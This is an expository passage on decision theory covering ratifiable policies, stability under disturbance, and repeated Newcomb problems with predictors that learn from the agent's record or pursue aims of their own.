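Three policies are ratifiable. The first is always choosing a, since a then yields 2 and b yields 0. The second is always choosing b, since b then yields 1 and a yields 0. The third is choosing a with probability p = 1/3, which makes both acts worth 2/3. This mixture is the worst policy, because V(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)² has its minimum at p = 1/3. Mixing hurts because the players get nothing when their random choices differ, whereas the man in Damascus gains from such mismatches.

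Bell and colleagues note that in any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. A single game can have several equilibria with very different payoffs, so ratifiability alone gives an agent no reason to prefer an average payoff of 2 to one of 1.

### Where the stable and the optimal policy part

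An agent's average payoff is V(p) = p Q₁(p) + (1 − p) Q₂(p). If the act values are differentiable, the product rule gives

V′(p) = [Q₁ − Q₂] + [p Q₁′ + (1 − p) Q₂′]

The first bracket is the gain from choosing the first act slightly more often while the prediction stays the same. The second is the gain from the predictor's response to the change. A mixture is ratifiable if the first bracket is zero, but it can be optimal only if the two brackets sum to zero. A mixture can therefore meet both conditions only if the second bracket is also zero.

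In Death in Damascus, both brackets equal 10 − 20p, so both are zero at p = 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, the first bracket is −K everywhere and the second is M f′(p), so, as before, f′(p) must equal K/M at an optimal mixture. With the small stakes and a proportional response, the brackets are −5 and +10. Their sum is positive at every p, so the agent should raise p to 1 to maximize its average payoff, even though two-boxing pays 5 more in each single round.

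A short calculation shows when the two conditions coincide. Assume two acts and a predictor that matches the agent's probabilities, as in the Damascus examples. Let u₁₂ be the payoff of the first act when the predictor expected the second, and u₂₁ the payoff of the second act when it expected the first. Working out both brackets gives

second bracket = first bracket + (u₂₁ − u₁₂)

The two conditions coincide whenever both kinds of wrong prediction give the agent the same payoff. Escaping Death has a payoff of 10 in either city, so the ratifiable mixture is optimal even in the asymmetric version. In Richter's problem, both mismatches have a payoff of 100. In Newcomb's problem, the conditions differ widely because a wrong prediction gives M + K to an agent who takes both boxes and nothing to an agent who takes one.

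A slight change to the Damascus story makes the ratifiable and optimal policies differ. Harper considers a man who gains 5 from staying in Damascus, whether or not Death finds him, because he can visit his mother there. Meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. If Death matches the man's probabilities, the ratifiable policy stays in Damascus with probability 0.525 and averages −47.5, while the optimal policy stays with probability 0.5125 and averages about −47.47. Harper himself recommends a probability of exactly 0.5, because in his version Death always goes to the likelier city, so favouring either city guarantees that Death will be there.

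Bell and colleagues have an example in which the optimal policy is not even weakly ratifiable. There are two acts, and p is the probability of the first:

- the first act is worth 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²
- the second act is worth −100(p − 1/2)²

The environment penalises the agent for departing from an even split, and the penalty is the same for both acts. The first bracket is therefore 1 at every p, so no mixture is weakly ratifiable. The average payoff is p − 100(p − 1/2)², which is highest at p = 101/200, where the agent earns 0.5025 per round. Always taking the first act is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and it averages −24. The only other weakly ratifiable policy, always taking the second act, averages −25.

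Against the majority-of-three predictor, the best policy for the small stakes is to one-box with probability p ≈ 0.908. Under this policy, one-boxing is worth 9.76 and two-boxing 14.76. An agent that compared these values would two-box more often and eventually lose most of its income.

### When a ratifiable policy exists

With two acts, some policy is always ratifiable if the act values vary continuously with p. Let D(p) = Q₁(p) − Q₂(p). If D(1) is zero or positive, always taking the first act is ratifiable. If D(0) is zero or negative, always taking the second is. Otherwise, D is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, so by continuity it equals zero at some p in between, and the mixture at that p is ratifiable.

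Bell and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of acts with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the tool behind many proofs that Nash equilibria exist. Halpern gives such a proof in detail. For each policy x, collect all the policies that would be best in a round in which the predictor has responded to x. Call this set the best replies to x. A policy is ratifiable exactly when it belongs to its own set of best replies. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a policy under the following conditions:

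- The policies form a closed, bounded and convex set. They do, since a policy is a list of probabilities that sum to 1, and any mixture of two policies is another policy.
- Each set of best replies is non-empty. This follows because a continuous payoff on a closed and bounded set has a maximum.
- Each set of best replies is convex. If two policies are equally good against a fixed prediction, a mixture of them is equally good too.
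- The best replies have no sudden gaps. If a sequence of policies approaches x, and best replies to them approach y, then y is a best reply to x. Continuity of the payoffs ensures this.

Halpern assumes that randomising carries no penalty, and that the agent's beliefs about the prediction given a mixture are the average of its beliefs given each pure act, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption means that the response function is a straight line. Halpern's proof uses this assumption to show that the payoffs are continuous. Bell and colleagues assume continuity directly, so their theorem also covers curved response functions such as the majority rule.

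Halpern shows that there may be no ratifiable strategy when a predictor guesses whether the agent will choose a red or a blue box and puts $1,000 in the other. Neither pure choice is ratifiable. If the predictor responds to mixtures in proportion, choosing each box with equal probability is ratifiable. But if it puts the money in the red box whenever it foresees any randomising, red is the better choice under every mixture, so no mixture is ratifiable either. Nozick's clause against randomisers also makes the predictor's response discontinuous, but always two-boxing remains ratifiable in his problem because two-boxing is worth K more however the predictor responds.

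A fee for randomising has a similar effect. If the man in Damascus must pay a small amount e whenever he mixes, an even split gets him 5 − e, but with Death's choice held fixed he would get 5 by going to one city. With the fee, no policy is ratifiable, whether mixed or pure. Judged by his average payoff, however, he should pay the fee as long as it is below 5, because mixing evenly still earns 5 − e per round and always going to the same city earns nothing.

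Philosophers disagree about how much these failures matter. Harper calls cases without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern replies that a penalty for randomising is not pathological, because randomising takes mental effort. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that a demon might foresee both that the agent will randomise and what the result will be, and warns against taking a solution for granted.

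### Small disturbances

An agent has no reason to leave a ratifiable policy, but may still drift off it through a mistake or a run of bad luck. The policy is robust only if the act values at the new p give the agent a reason to return. For a mixture, this depends on the slope of D(p) where it crosses zero. If D is falling there, the first act becomes the worse one when the agent uses it too often, so the agent has a reason to use it less. If D is rising, whichever act the agent overuses becomes the better one, and the drift continues.

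In Death in Damascus, D(p) = 10 − 20p has a negative slope. If a man stays in Damascus with probability 0.6, Damascus is worth 4 and Aleppo 6, so he should go to Aleppo more often. In the coordination game, D(p) = 3p − 1 has a positive slope. At p = 0.34, a is worth 0.68 and b is worth 0.66, so the agent plays a more often. This raises the value of a further, until the agent always plays a. An agent that starts at p = 0.32 ends up always playing b. A pure policy passes the test if its act is strictly better than the other, because a small change in p cannot reverse a strict difference.

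| Problem | Ratifiable policy | After a small disturbance | Average payoff | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, stakes 10 and 5, f(p) = p | always both boxes | returns | 5 | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus with probability 1/2 | returns | 5 | 5 |
| Asymmetric version | Damascus with probability 1/3 | returns | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | always a | returns | 2 | 2 |
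| Coordination game | always b | returns | 1 | 2 |
| Coordination game | a with probability 1/3 | moves away | 0.67 | 2 |
| Penalty for uneven mixing | always the first act | returns | −24 | 0.50 |

The test rules out the worst policy in the coordination game but keeps the one that earns −24. It separates stability from payoff more sharply in Newcomb's problem. An agent moved away from always two-boxing has a reason to return to it from any p, while an agent moved away from always one-boxing never has a reason to return.

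Whether an agent returns also depends on how far it moves at each step. If the man chooses Damascus with probability p = 0.51, his best reply is to go to Aleppo every time, not just slightly more often. If he adopts that reply as his whole policy, Death follows him to Aleppo. His next best reply is always to stay in Damascus, where Death follows him again, so he keeps switching cities forever and always meets Death. If he instead changes p each round by s times the difference D(p), his distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 20s each time. He then settles at one half if s is below 0.1, and overshoots by more and more if s is larger.

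With two acts and continuous payoffs, some ratifiable policy passes the slope test, except in borderline ties, because a payoff difference that starts positive and ends negative must fall through zero at least once. With three acts, there may be no such policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of three acts, and the learning agents they study tend to move away from that mixture when they are near it.

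### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

Harper thinks a rational agent should consider only its ratifiable options and then choose the one with the highest ordinary causal expected utility. He argues that an agent who commits to anything else immediately gains evidence that the commitment was a mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates this with a white box and a black box. Before deciding, you think the white box is as likely to hold a million dollars as a single dollar, so opening it looks far better than opening the black one. But if you choose the white box, a good predictor has almost certainly put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black box. An agent that ignored this evidence every round would collect about a dollar each time.

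Restricting the choice to ratifiable options can look foolish if the agent may not mix. Harper discusses a game that Skyrms devised, with three shells and a very good predictor:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

The only ratifiable pure choice is shell 1, which pays ten cents. If the agent can mix and the predictor matches its probabilities, taking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it is worth $73.33. Harper considers this mixture the intuitively rational choice, and for a single round it is better than ten cents. But over many rounds, the agent could average about $82.59 by taking shell 2 with probability 0.481 and shell 3 otherwise. That mixture is not ratifiable, because under it shell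 2 is worth $50 more than shell 3.

Halpern does not think ratifiability is always appropriate. He agrees with the philosopher James Joyce that the agent should choose the best act by causal standards, and says of any later regret, "so be it". Skyrms takes a middle position. He proves that if an act stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the agent's beliefs change continuously, then the act maximises causal expected utility at that moment. A causal theorist therefore cannot go wrong by looking for a ratifiable act. But Skyrms says that a deliberator who can see that no act is ratifiable may choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regrets.

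The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the cases with no ratifiable option, or with several, as an open problem. One proposal is to rank acts by their degree of ratifiability, meaning how much better an act is than the alternative, given that the agent chooses it. In the coordination game this favours a, whose advantage is 2, over b, whose advantage is 1. In asymmetric Damascus, if the man must choose a city outright, it favours Aleppo, which is worse than the alternative by 5, over Damascus, which is worse by 10. But always going to Aleppo averages only 5, while the mixture averages 6.67.

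An evidential theorist can object more simply that the requirement makes a player of repeated Newcomb poorer. Harper's argument shows that a committed one-boxer could have had an extra $1,000 in every round, but not that any policy of taking the extra $1,000 would have kept the millions. Causal theorists can accept the loss, as they do for a single choice, because they evaluate the act rather than the policy.

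Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to remove the conflict by changing the agent's beliefs instead of its decision rule. They start from the argument that an agent who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to one-box. If it gives equal probability to being the simulation and being the real agent, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. That is half of V′(p) under a proportional response, M − K = $999,000. The agent's uncertainty about who it is adds the second bracket to its comparison of acts. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with suitably generalised beliefs of this sort, a ratificationist causal theory permits every optimal policy, as long as the response function is differentiable. They also find problems with discontinuous response functions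 in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind always make the optimal policy permissible.

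## Predictors that learn from past choices

A record-reading predictor forecasts the agent's next choice by applying a rule to the list of earlier choices, so it needs no access to the agent's thoughts or source code. If the rule never changes, it is part of the agent's environment, and an agent who knows it can work out how each choice will affect later boxes. If the predictor instead picked its rule to serve its own aims, the problem would become a game between two players.

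### The record as a state

The agent now has an ordinary planning problem. Its state is whatever the rule takes from the record, such as the last choice or a running count. The state settles what is in the opaque box this round, and the state and the agent's act together settle the next state. Write W(s) for the highest discounted total the agent can get from state s onwards, B(s) for the contents of the opaque box (M or nothing), and s₁ and s₂ for the states that follow one-boxing and two-boxing. Then

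W(s) = B(s) + the larger of δW(s₁) and K + δW(s₂)

B(s) stands outside the comparison because the agent takes the opaque box either way. One-boxing is best when

δ[W(s₁) − W(s₂)] ≥ K

The left side is the value of a better record from the next round on, and the right side is what the agent gives up in the current round to get it. The figures below are calculations that assume the agent knows the rule and remembers its own choices, and that the predictor applies the rule without error, except where stated.

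### Expecting a repeat

The simplest rule expects the agent to do whatever it did last time. The box is full after one-boxing and empty after two-boxing, and the record has no other effect, so W(s₁) and W(s₂) differ by exactly M. One-boxing is therefore best when

δ ≥ K/M

The threshold is 0.001 with the standard prizes and 0.5 with the small stakes. It is 0.1 with the prizes in Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), which cuts the large prize to $10,000.

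In any round, taking one box brings M a round later and taking both brings K at once, whatever the agent did before. So if δ is above the threshold, even an agent that has taken both boxes for years should switch immediately. If δ is below the threshold, the agent should always take both.

One-boxing requires a higher discount factor if the predictor does not always forecast a repeat or if it responds with a delay. Suppose it forecasts a repeat of the last choice with probability R and the opposite choice otherwise. One-boxing then raises the chance of a full box next time from 1 − R to R, and the condition becomes δ ≥ K/[(2R − 1)M]. At R = 0.9, the minimum δ is 0.00125 with the standard prizes and 0.625 with the small ones. With the standard prizes, an agent that does not discount at all should one-box if R is at least 0.5005. EDT has the same threshold for a single round, but here the reason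 to one-box is that it causes a higher chance of a full box next time. If the forecast instead depends on the choice made ten rounds earlier, the agent has to wait ten rounds for the reward, so δ¹⁰ must be at least K/M. That takes a discount factor of 0.501 with the standard prizes and 0.933 with the small ones.

An agent might try to outwit the rule by alternating. The predictor then expects one-boxing whenever the agent takes both boxes, and two-boxing whenever it takes one, so it is wrong in every round. The agent alternately gets M + K and nothing, an average of $500,500. A constant one-boxer, whom the predictor always gets right, earns nearly twice as much. An agent that one-boxes in a fraction q of the rounds finds the box full in a fraction q of them, whatever the order of its choices. Its long-run average is qM + (1 − q)K, the same straight line as under the proportional response,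 and is highest at q = 1.

### Expecting the majority

Suppose the predictor counts all past choices and fills the opaque box only if one-boxing is ahead. The agent can take one box when one-boxing leads by one, which raises the lead to two, and then take both boxes, which lowers it back to one. The opaque box is full every time, so the agent's payoff alternates between M and M + K and averages $1,000,500, or 12.5 with the small stakes. The predictor expects one-boxing in every round and is right only half the time.

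Alternating between taking one box and taking both earns an average of $1,000,500 per round, and no strategy has a higher long-run average. If an agent kept taking both boxes in more than half of all rounds, one-boxing would permanently lose its lead among past choices, and the opaque box would be empty in every later round. Alternation averages $500,500 when the predictor looks only at the last choice.

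A predictor might count only the most recent choices. If it uses the last three, the agent can repeat the cycle one box, one box, both boxes, so that two of any three consecutive choices are one-boxing. The table gives the best cycle for several lengths of memory.

| Choices counted | Best cycle | Average (M = 10, K = 5) | Average (standard prizes) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | always one box | 10 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
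| Last 3 | 2 one-boxings, 1 two-boxing | 11.67 | $1,000,333 | 0.667 |
| Last 5 | 3 one-boxings, 2 two-boxings | 12 | $1,000,400 | 0.6 |
| Last 101 | 51 one-boxings, 50 two-boxings | 12.48 | $1,000,495 | 0.505 |
| Whole record | one box and both by turns | 12.5 | $1,000,500 | 0.5 |

Every row reaches the ceiling M + K(1 − R), because all the errors favour the agent. Against a policy-reader that goes by the majority of three draws, the agent averages at most 10.22 at the small stakes. An agent that randomised with a fixed p and ignored the record would do no better against the record-reader, because it would give the record-reader three independent draws from its policy. An agent that consults the record does better by taking both boxes exactly when doing so will not tip the count.

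A long memory is less kind to an agent with a bad history. Suppose two-boxings outnumber one-boxings by D over the whole record. The agent must then one-box D + 1 times, and find the box empty each time, before it meets a full one. From then on it can keep the narrow lead, so the effort is worthwhile if

δᴰ⁺¹ [M + δK/(1 + δ)] ≥ K

With δ = 0.99, an agent should work off a deficit of up to 686 at the standard prizes, or up to 90 at the small stakes. If the deficit is larger, it does better to take both boxes forever. Two agents with the same preferences, facing the same rule, can therefore settle into opposite habits, each optimal given the agent's past. An agent that instead maximizes its long-run average payoff should work off any finite deficit.

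### Detecting patterns

A better predictor would notice an obvious pattern like alternation. It could keep one count of what the agent has done after one-boxing and another of what it has done after two-boxing. It then forecasts whichever act has more often followed the agent's latest choice, and leaves the box empty if the two acts have followed it equally often. After a few rounds it predicts every step of an alternation correctly. The agent then gets M when it takes one box and K when it takes both, for an average of $500,500. Alternation earns the same average against a predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice, even though that predictor is always wrong.

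Any sequence that the predictor fully foresees averages qM + (1 − q)K, which cannot exceed M. Whether an agent needs randomness to average more than M depends on how much the predictor can detect. In the cycle one, one, both, both, each act follows each act equally often, so the agent can keep one-boxing ahead by one or two both in the count of acts that follow one-boxing and in the count of acts that follow two-boxing. After a few empty boxes at the start, the opaque box is always full, and the agent averages $1,000,500 without randomizing.

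A predictor that used the last two choices would foresee every choice in this cycle and cut the average back to $500,500. The agent could respond with a longer cycle, and it can beat a memory of any fixed length by keeping its own copy of the predictor's counts. It takes one box whenever one-boxing leads by one in the count that applies, and both boxes whenever the lead is two. The agent needs real randomness once the predictor can recognise whatever method the agent uses, including this one. If the agent one-boxes at random with a probability p just above 1/2, such a predictor can do no better than forecast one-boxing every time, and the agent's long-run average is just under $1,000,500.

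Random play has a start-up cost that the long-run average hides. While the counts are still short, an unlucky run can put two-boxing level or ahead, and the next box that depends on that count is empty. Over the whole game, an agent with a fixed p above 1/2 can expect

p/(2p − 1)²

empty boxes for each count. With p = 0.6 and two counts that makes 30. At the standard prizes the agent gains only $400 a round over constant one-boxing, so it needs about 72,500 rounds to make up the loss. With p = 0.51 the expected number is 2,550, and the agent needs more than five million rounds. A predictor with a longer memory keeps more counts, and each additional count adds to the bill. At the small stakes p = 0.6 recovers its cost in about 145 rounds, so how soon mixing pays depends heavily on the size of the prizes.

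### When the agent knows which round is last

A good record has no value in the last round, because no later prediction depends on it. Suppose there are 100 rounds at the small stakes, the agent does not discount, and the predictor fills the box in the first round and afterwards expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. The agent should one-box for 99 rounds and take both boxes in the last, earning 99 × 10 + 15 = 1,005. If it always took both, it would earn 15 in the first round and 5 in each of the other 99, or 510 in total.

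Schwarz gets the same totals, $1,005 and $510, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player in that game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Your opponent in his example plays tit-for-tat, cooperating after you cooperate and defecting after you defect, just as this predictor fills the box after you one-box and leaves it empty after you two-box.

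Cooperation between two strategic players can break down completely when they know which round is last. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* describes the backward induction argument for this. Neither player can gain by cooperating in the last round, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before cannot earn any goodwill, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the argument requires an opponent who thinks about what the agent will do in the last round. A predictor with a mechanical rule fills the box in round 100 because the agent took one box in round 99, even though the agent is certain to take both this time. One-boxing in any round up to the 99th therefore still earns the million in the round after it.

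The length of the final run of two-boxing depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor goes by the choice made ten rounds earlier, the agent's last ten choices don't affect any box, so the agent should take both boxes in each of the last ten rounds. Under the majority rule with a blank record and 100 rounds, the agent can one-box 50 times and then take both boxes 50 times. One-boxing keeps its majority until the final round, and the agent earns the same total as it would by keeping a narrow majority throughout.

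An agent often does not know when the game will end. Spohn notes that a discount factor can represent the player's probability of another round. With the standard prizes and a predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice, an agent with no other reason to discount should therefore one-box as long as it thinks there is at least one chance in 1,000 of playing again. Spohn doubts that an uncertain end restores the case for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because we are all sure to play at most, say, a million times in our lives. That doubt does not apply here, since even a known last round gives the agent no reason to two-box in earlier rounds.

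### Mackie and Sorensen on repeated play

According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, Mackie groups a predictor that learns from one round to the next with two other cases, a hidden trapdoor that removes the million if the player takes both boxes and causation that runs backwards in time. He holds that two-boxing causes the loss of the million in all three, so one-boxing is clearly reasonable. This is right for a patient agent facing a predictor that expects a repeat, but it is too quick as a general verdict on learning predictors, because a single choice may have little effect on later predictions. Under the majority rule, an agent whose past one-box choices outnumber its two-box choices by two loses nothing by taking both boxes once.

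Mackie also considered a predictor that a player could systematically fool. He thought the best character to have would be one that looks like a one-boxer's but gives in to temptation at the last minute. In a repeated game, the player must appear each time as "a reformed character" who will take only the closed box, and then take both. If this worked, the player would collect M + K in every round, the most that any strategy could earn. It could work only on a predictor that judges character afresh each time and ignores the record, since all the rules above use the agent's past choices. To convince a predictor that expects the last choice to be repeated, the player would have to actually one-box for a round. Alternating between one-boxing and two-boxing against that predictor averages $5,500 per round at Mackie's prizes, compared with $10,000 for always one-boxing.

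The philosopher Roy Sorensen wrote a 1985 article in *Synthese* on the iterated versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Spohn credits him with the name and wording of the "mirror principle", an idea that goes back to Lawrence Davis in 1977. The principle is that two rational agents with the same evidence and preferences will make the same choice unless they choose at random. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma are sure of this, each expects the other to make the same choice they do, so cooperation looks like the only rational choice even in a single round.

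Spohn accepts the principle but thinks it is incomplete, because it leaves open how rational agents get from their evidence to a choice. If both agents use standard game theory, they will defect, and the principle will still be true. The principle has the same gap when applied to one agent at two dates. It would give the predictor a reason to expect a repeat, as long as nothing relevant in the agent's evidence had changed, but the predictor would still need the record to predict which choice the agent will repeat. The exemption for random choices also matters, since an agent that mixes can choose differently in two rounds with the same evidence and preferences.

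### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

A predictor that learns from the agent's choices violates Neal's condition that nobody have a motive to influence later predictions. Leslie (1991) makes a related point about backward causation, saying that there would be no paradox if one-boxing were known to cause the professor's prediction of it. Schwarz makes a parallel complaint about the prisoner's dilemma. He says that if cooperation is your best choice against someone who plays tit-for-tat, you are not playing a true prisoner's dilemma, and that "there's nothing interesting to say" about iterated versions of a true one.

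A stronger form of the objection is that an agent who knows both the rule and the record can work out what is in the opaque box before choosing. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents, so under both EDT and CDT, taking both boxes is worth K more than taking one when that round is considered alone. Any reason to take one box comes from later rounds.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, regards Nozick's set-up as ambiguous between a single game and a repeated one. Drawing on game theory, he recommends taking one box if the problem recurs an indefinite number of times and both boxes if it occurs once, and he suggests that one-boxers and two-boxers have been picturing different cases. That may explain some people's intuitions, but it does not settle the disputed case, because Nozick's agent knows that the boxes are already set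 and has no later round to consider. Schmidt-Petri's advice for the repeated case also holds only if the predictor responds to the agent's past choices and the agent cares enough about future rounds.

A better defence starts from the philosopher Simon Burgess's division of the problem into two stages, which *Newcomb's problem* also describes. In the first stage, the predictor is still gathering information, and the player can influence the prediction by committing to one box. In the second, the information is complete, and Burgess agrees that a player who has reached this stage should take both boxes. When the predictor reads the record of past choices, each choice belongs to both stages, because it comes too late to affect the current box but can still affect later ones. One could reserve the name "Newcomb's problem" for games in which no choice influences a later prediction, but a hundred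 rounds would then be a hundred separate problems with their payoffs added up.

The original puzzle also returns if the agent forgets its past choices. Suppose an agent repeats its previous choice in 90 per cent of rounds but cannot remember what it was. The predictor always expects a repeat, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. For this agent, taking one box is evidence that it took one box last time, and therefore that the opaque box is full. Habit and forgetting are thus enough to produce Newcomb's problem with R = 0.9. Until the last round, the agent also has a causal reason to take one box, because its choice determines whether the next opaque box is full. In the last round it has only the evidential reason, and the two theories recommend opposite choices.

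## Predictors with aims of their own

A predictor that follows a fixed majority rule keeps following it even when an agent exploits it and makes half its predictions wrong, whereas one that wanted to be right would change the rule. Suppose the predictor earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one, and cares about nothing else. Newcomb's problem is then a game between two players, and the predictor's behaviour must follow from its own interests.

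### A single round

| | Predictor fills the opaque box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | M, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K, 0 | K, 1 |

In each cell the agent's payoff comes first. Both players know the table, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Since two-boxing dominates, there is only one Nash equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. In it, the agent takes both boxes and earns K, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and earns 1.

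The predictor is always right in this equilibrium, though it only needs to understand the agent's incentives. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, criticises earlier writers for missing this. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1972), for example, assumed that the predictor tries to maximise its chance of being right, but also fixed that chance in advance. Weber objects that a fixed accuracy is generally inconsistent with the game's equilibrium.

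The agent does much better if it can commit to a policy before the predictor moves. The threshold at 1/2 now follows from the predictor's aims, because a predictor that reads the policy is right most often if it forecasts the likelier act. As before, one-boxing every time earns M, and one-boxing with probability p just above 1/2 earns almost M + K/2. Game theorists call this upper limit the Stackelberg payoff. The predictor would prefer the agent to choose p = 1, which would make it always right instead of barely more than half the time, but it cannot force the agent to do so.

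### The prisoner's dilemma

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. In his version, two separated prisoners may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. Neither can affect whether they get their own million, but each may think that the other will probably choose as they do. The partner takes the predictor's place. Lewis says that nobody has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could support one, such as the choice of a replica in the same situation.

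EDT and CDT can disagree even when the replica is a poor one. Lewis averages the agent's estimates of the predictor's reliability given each act. The two theories disagree whenever this average exceeds the earlier threshold for R, even if the accuracy differs between the acts. Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the two prisoners were.

His argument concerns each prisoner's decision, and a partner in the dilemma is still a different kind of opponent from a predictor that wants to be right. If I am sure to decline the thousand, my partner still does better by taking theirs, whereas the predictor's best reply to one-boxing is to fill the box. Steven Brams had noted a related asymmetry in 1975. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, he calls the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem and resolves it by assuming that both players' choices are predictable,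 instead of just one's.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) points out that a player who meets a new opponent in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma never gets any cooperation, because each opponent cheats. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxing can persist even with a new predictor every round.

### A lasting predictor

First let the same two players meet in every round, with no last round, and let both remember everything. Consider these strategies:

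- The predictor expects one-boxing until the agent takes both boxes once, and expects two-boxing forever after that.
- The agent takes one box as long as it has never taken both, and takes both forever after a single lapse.

On the scale of a per-round average, an agent that never lapses earns M. An agent that lapses now earns M + K in this round and K in every later one, which comes to

(1 − δ)(M + K) + δK = (1 − δ)M + K

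Keeping to one box is at least as good when M ≥ (1 − δ)M + K, which simplifies to

δ ≥ K/M

This is the same threshold as against a fixed rule that expects the last choice again.

The predictor's strategy must also be a best reply. The agent takes one box before any lapse and both boxes after a lapse, and the predictor expects this in each case. The predictor therefore earns 1 in every round, and no other prediction could earn more, so it has no reason to abandon the threat once the agent has lapsed.

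The rule that expects a repeat is less credible. A patient agent that had lapsed once would immediately go back to taking one box, so the rule's next forecast would be wrong. A predictor that foresaw this would fill the box to predict correctly, and the lapse would cost the agent nothing. The permanent punishment avoids this problem because the agent does keep taking both boxes.

Punishment doesn't need to last forever. Suppose that after a lapse the agent takes both boxes for n rounds, the predictor expects this, and then they both start afresh. The agent loses M − K in each of those rounds, so the threat works if

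K ≤ (M − K)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

With the standard prizes, one round of punishment is enough if δ is at least 0.001001. With the small stakes, one round is never enough, because a later loss of 5 cannot outweigh an immediate gain of 5. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.618, and ten rounds are enough if δ is just above 0.5. A shorter punishment would suit an agent that sometimes takes both boxes by mistake.

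### Many equilibria

Two-boxing in every round is also an equilibrium, at every discount factor. If the predictor expects two-boxing regardless of the agent's past choices, an agent that takes one box gets nothing that round instead of K and does no better in later rounds. If the agent always takes both boxes, any other prediction is wrong.

There are many more equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that in a two-player game, any individually rational payoffs can arise in a perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. In a perfect equilibrium, no player makes a threat it would refuse to carry out. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets more than it could secure however the other played. The agent can always secure K by taking both boxes. The predictor can secure an accuracy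 of only 1/2, because the agent could toss a fair coin every round. Individually rational payoffs therefore require the predictor to be right more than half the time, and the ceiling M + K(1 − R) then limits the agent to just under M + K/2. A patient agent's average could be anything from K to almost its commitment payoff.

For instance, the predictor could fill the box every round while the agent takes both boxes in every third round. At the small stakes, the agent averages 11.67 and the predictor is right two-thirds of the time. The predictor knows which rounds it will get wrong, but it accepts these errors because the agent would otherwise choose by coin toss for a long time, reducing the predictor's accuracy to one half.

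Repetition thus allows one-boxing in equilibrium but does not guarantee it. This is a difficulty for Schmidt-Petri, who starts from Lewis's identification of the two problems. His advice to take both boxes in a single game is right if both players follow the table above. But his advice to take one box in an indefinitely repeated game needs a reason to expect an equilibrium with one-boxing instead of the one with permanent two-boxing, where taking one box would cost the agent K.

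Schmidt-Petri also argues that the symmetry of the dilemma makes two payoff-maximising players behave alike, so an accurate predictor needs no supernatural powers. But two players who always defect also behave alike, and in the single game the argument explains the predictor's accuracy only if the predictor leaves every box empty. Nobody would then have become a millionaire by taking one box. A better defence is that both players could agree to the one-boxing equilibrium, since the agent gains $999,000 a round and the predictor loses nothing. But the predictor earns 1 in either equilibrium, so it has no incentive to help the agent reach the better one.

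### A known last round

If both players know which round is last, the backward induction argument applies in full. The predictor foresees two-boxing in the last round whatever the agent's record, so one-boxing in the round before gains the agent nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over 100 rounds at the small stakes, the agent earns 500 in total, compared with 1,005 against a predictor that mechanically predicts the agent will repeat its previous choice. Weber reports that Sorensen reached the same conclusion about finite repetitions of Lewis's game, where both players end up poor. Here only the agent ends up poor, because the predictor is right every time.

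Spohn's doubt about uncertain endings also applies here, because the reasoning can start from any upper limit on the number of rounds, as long as both players know that limit.

But a small doubt about the agent is enough to stop most of the unravelling. Suppose the predictor thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the agent is committed to always taking one box. An ordinary agent that does not discount future payoffs can benefit by imitating a committed one. In the last round the ordinary agent takes both boxes, so the predictor fills the box only if it thinks the agent is at least 50% likely to be committed. In the round before, the ordinary agent can take one box just often enough that seeing it do so raises the predictor's belief to 1/2. The predictor will then fill the box in that earlier round if its belief is above 1/4. The required belief halves with each additional round remaining.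 With ten rounds left it is 1/1,024, which is below the predictor's initial 1/1,000.

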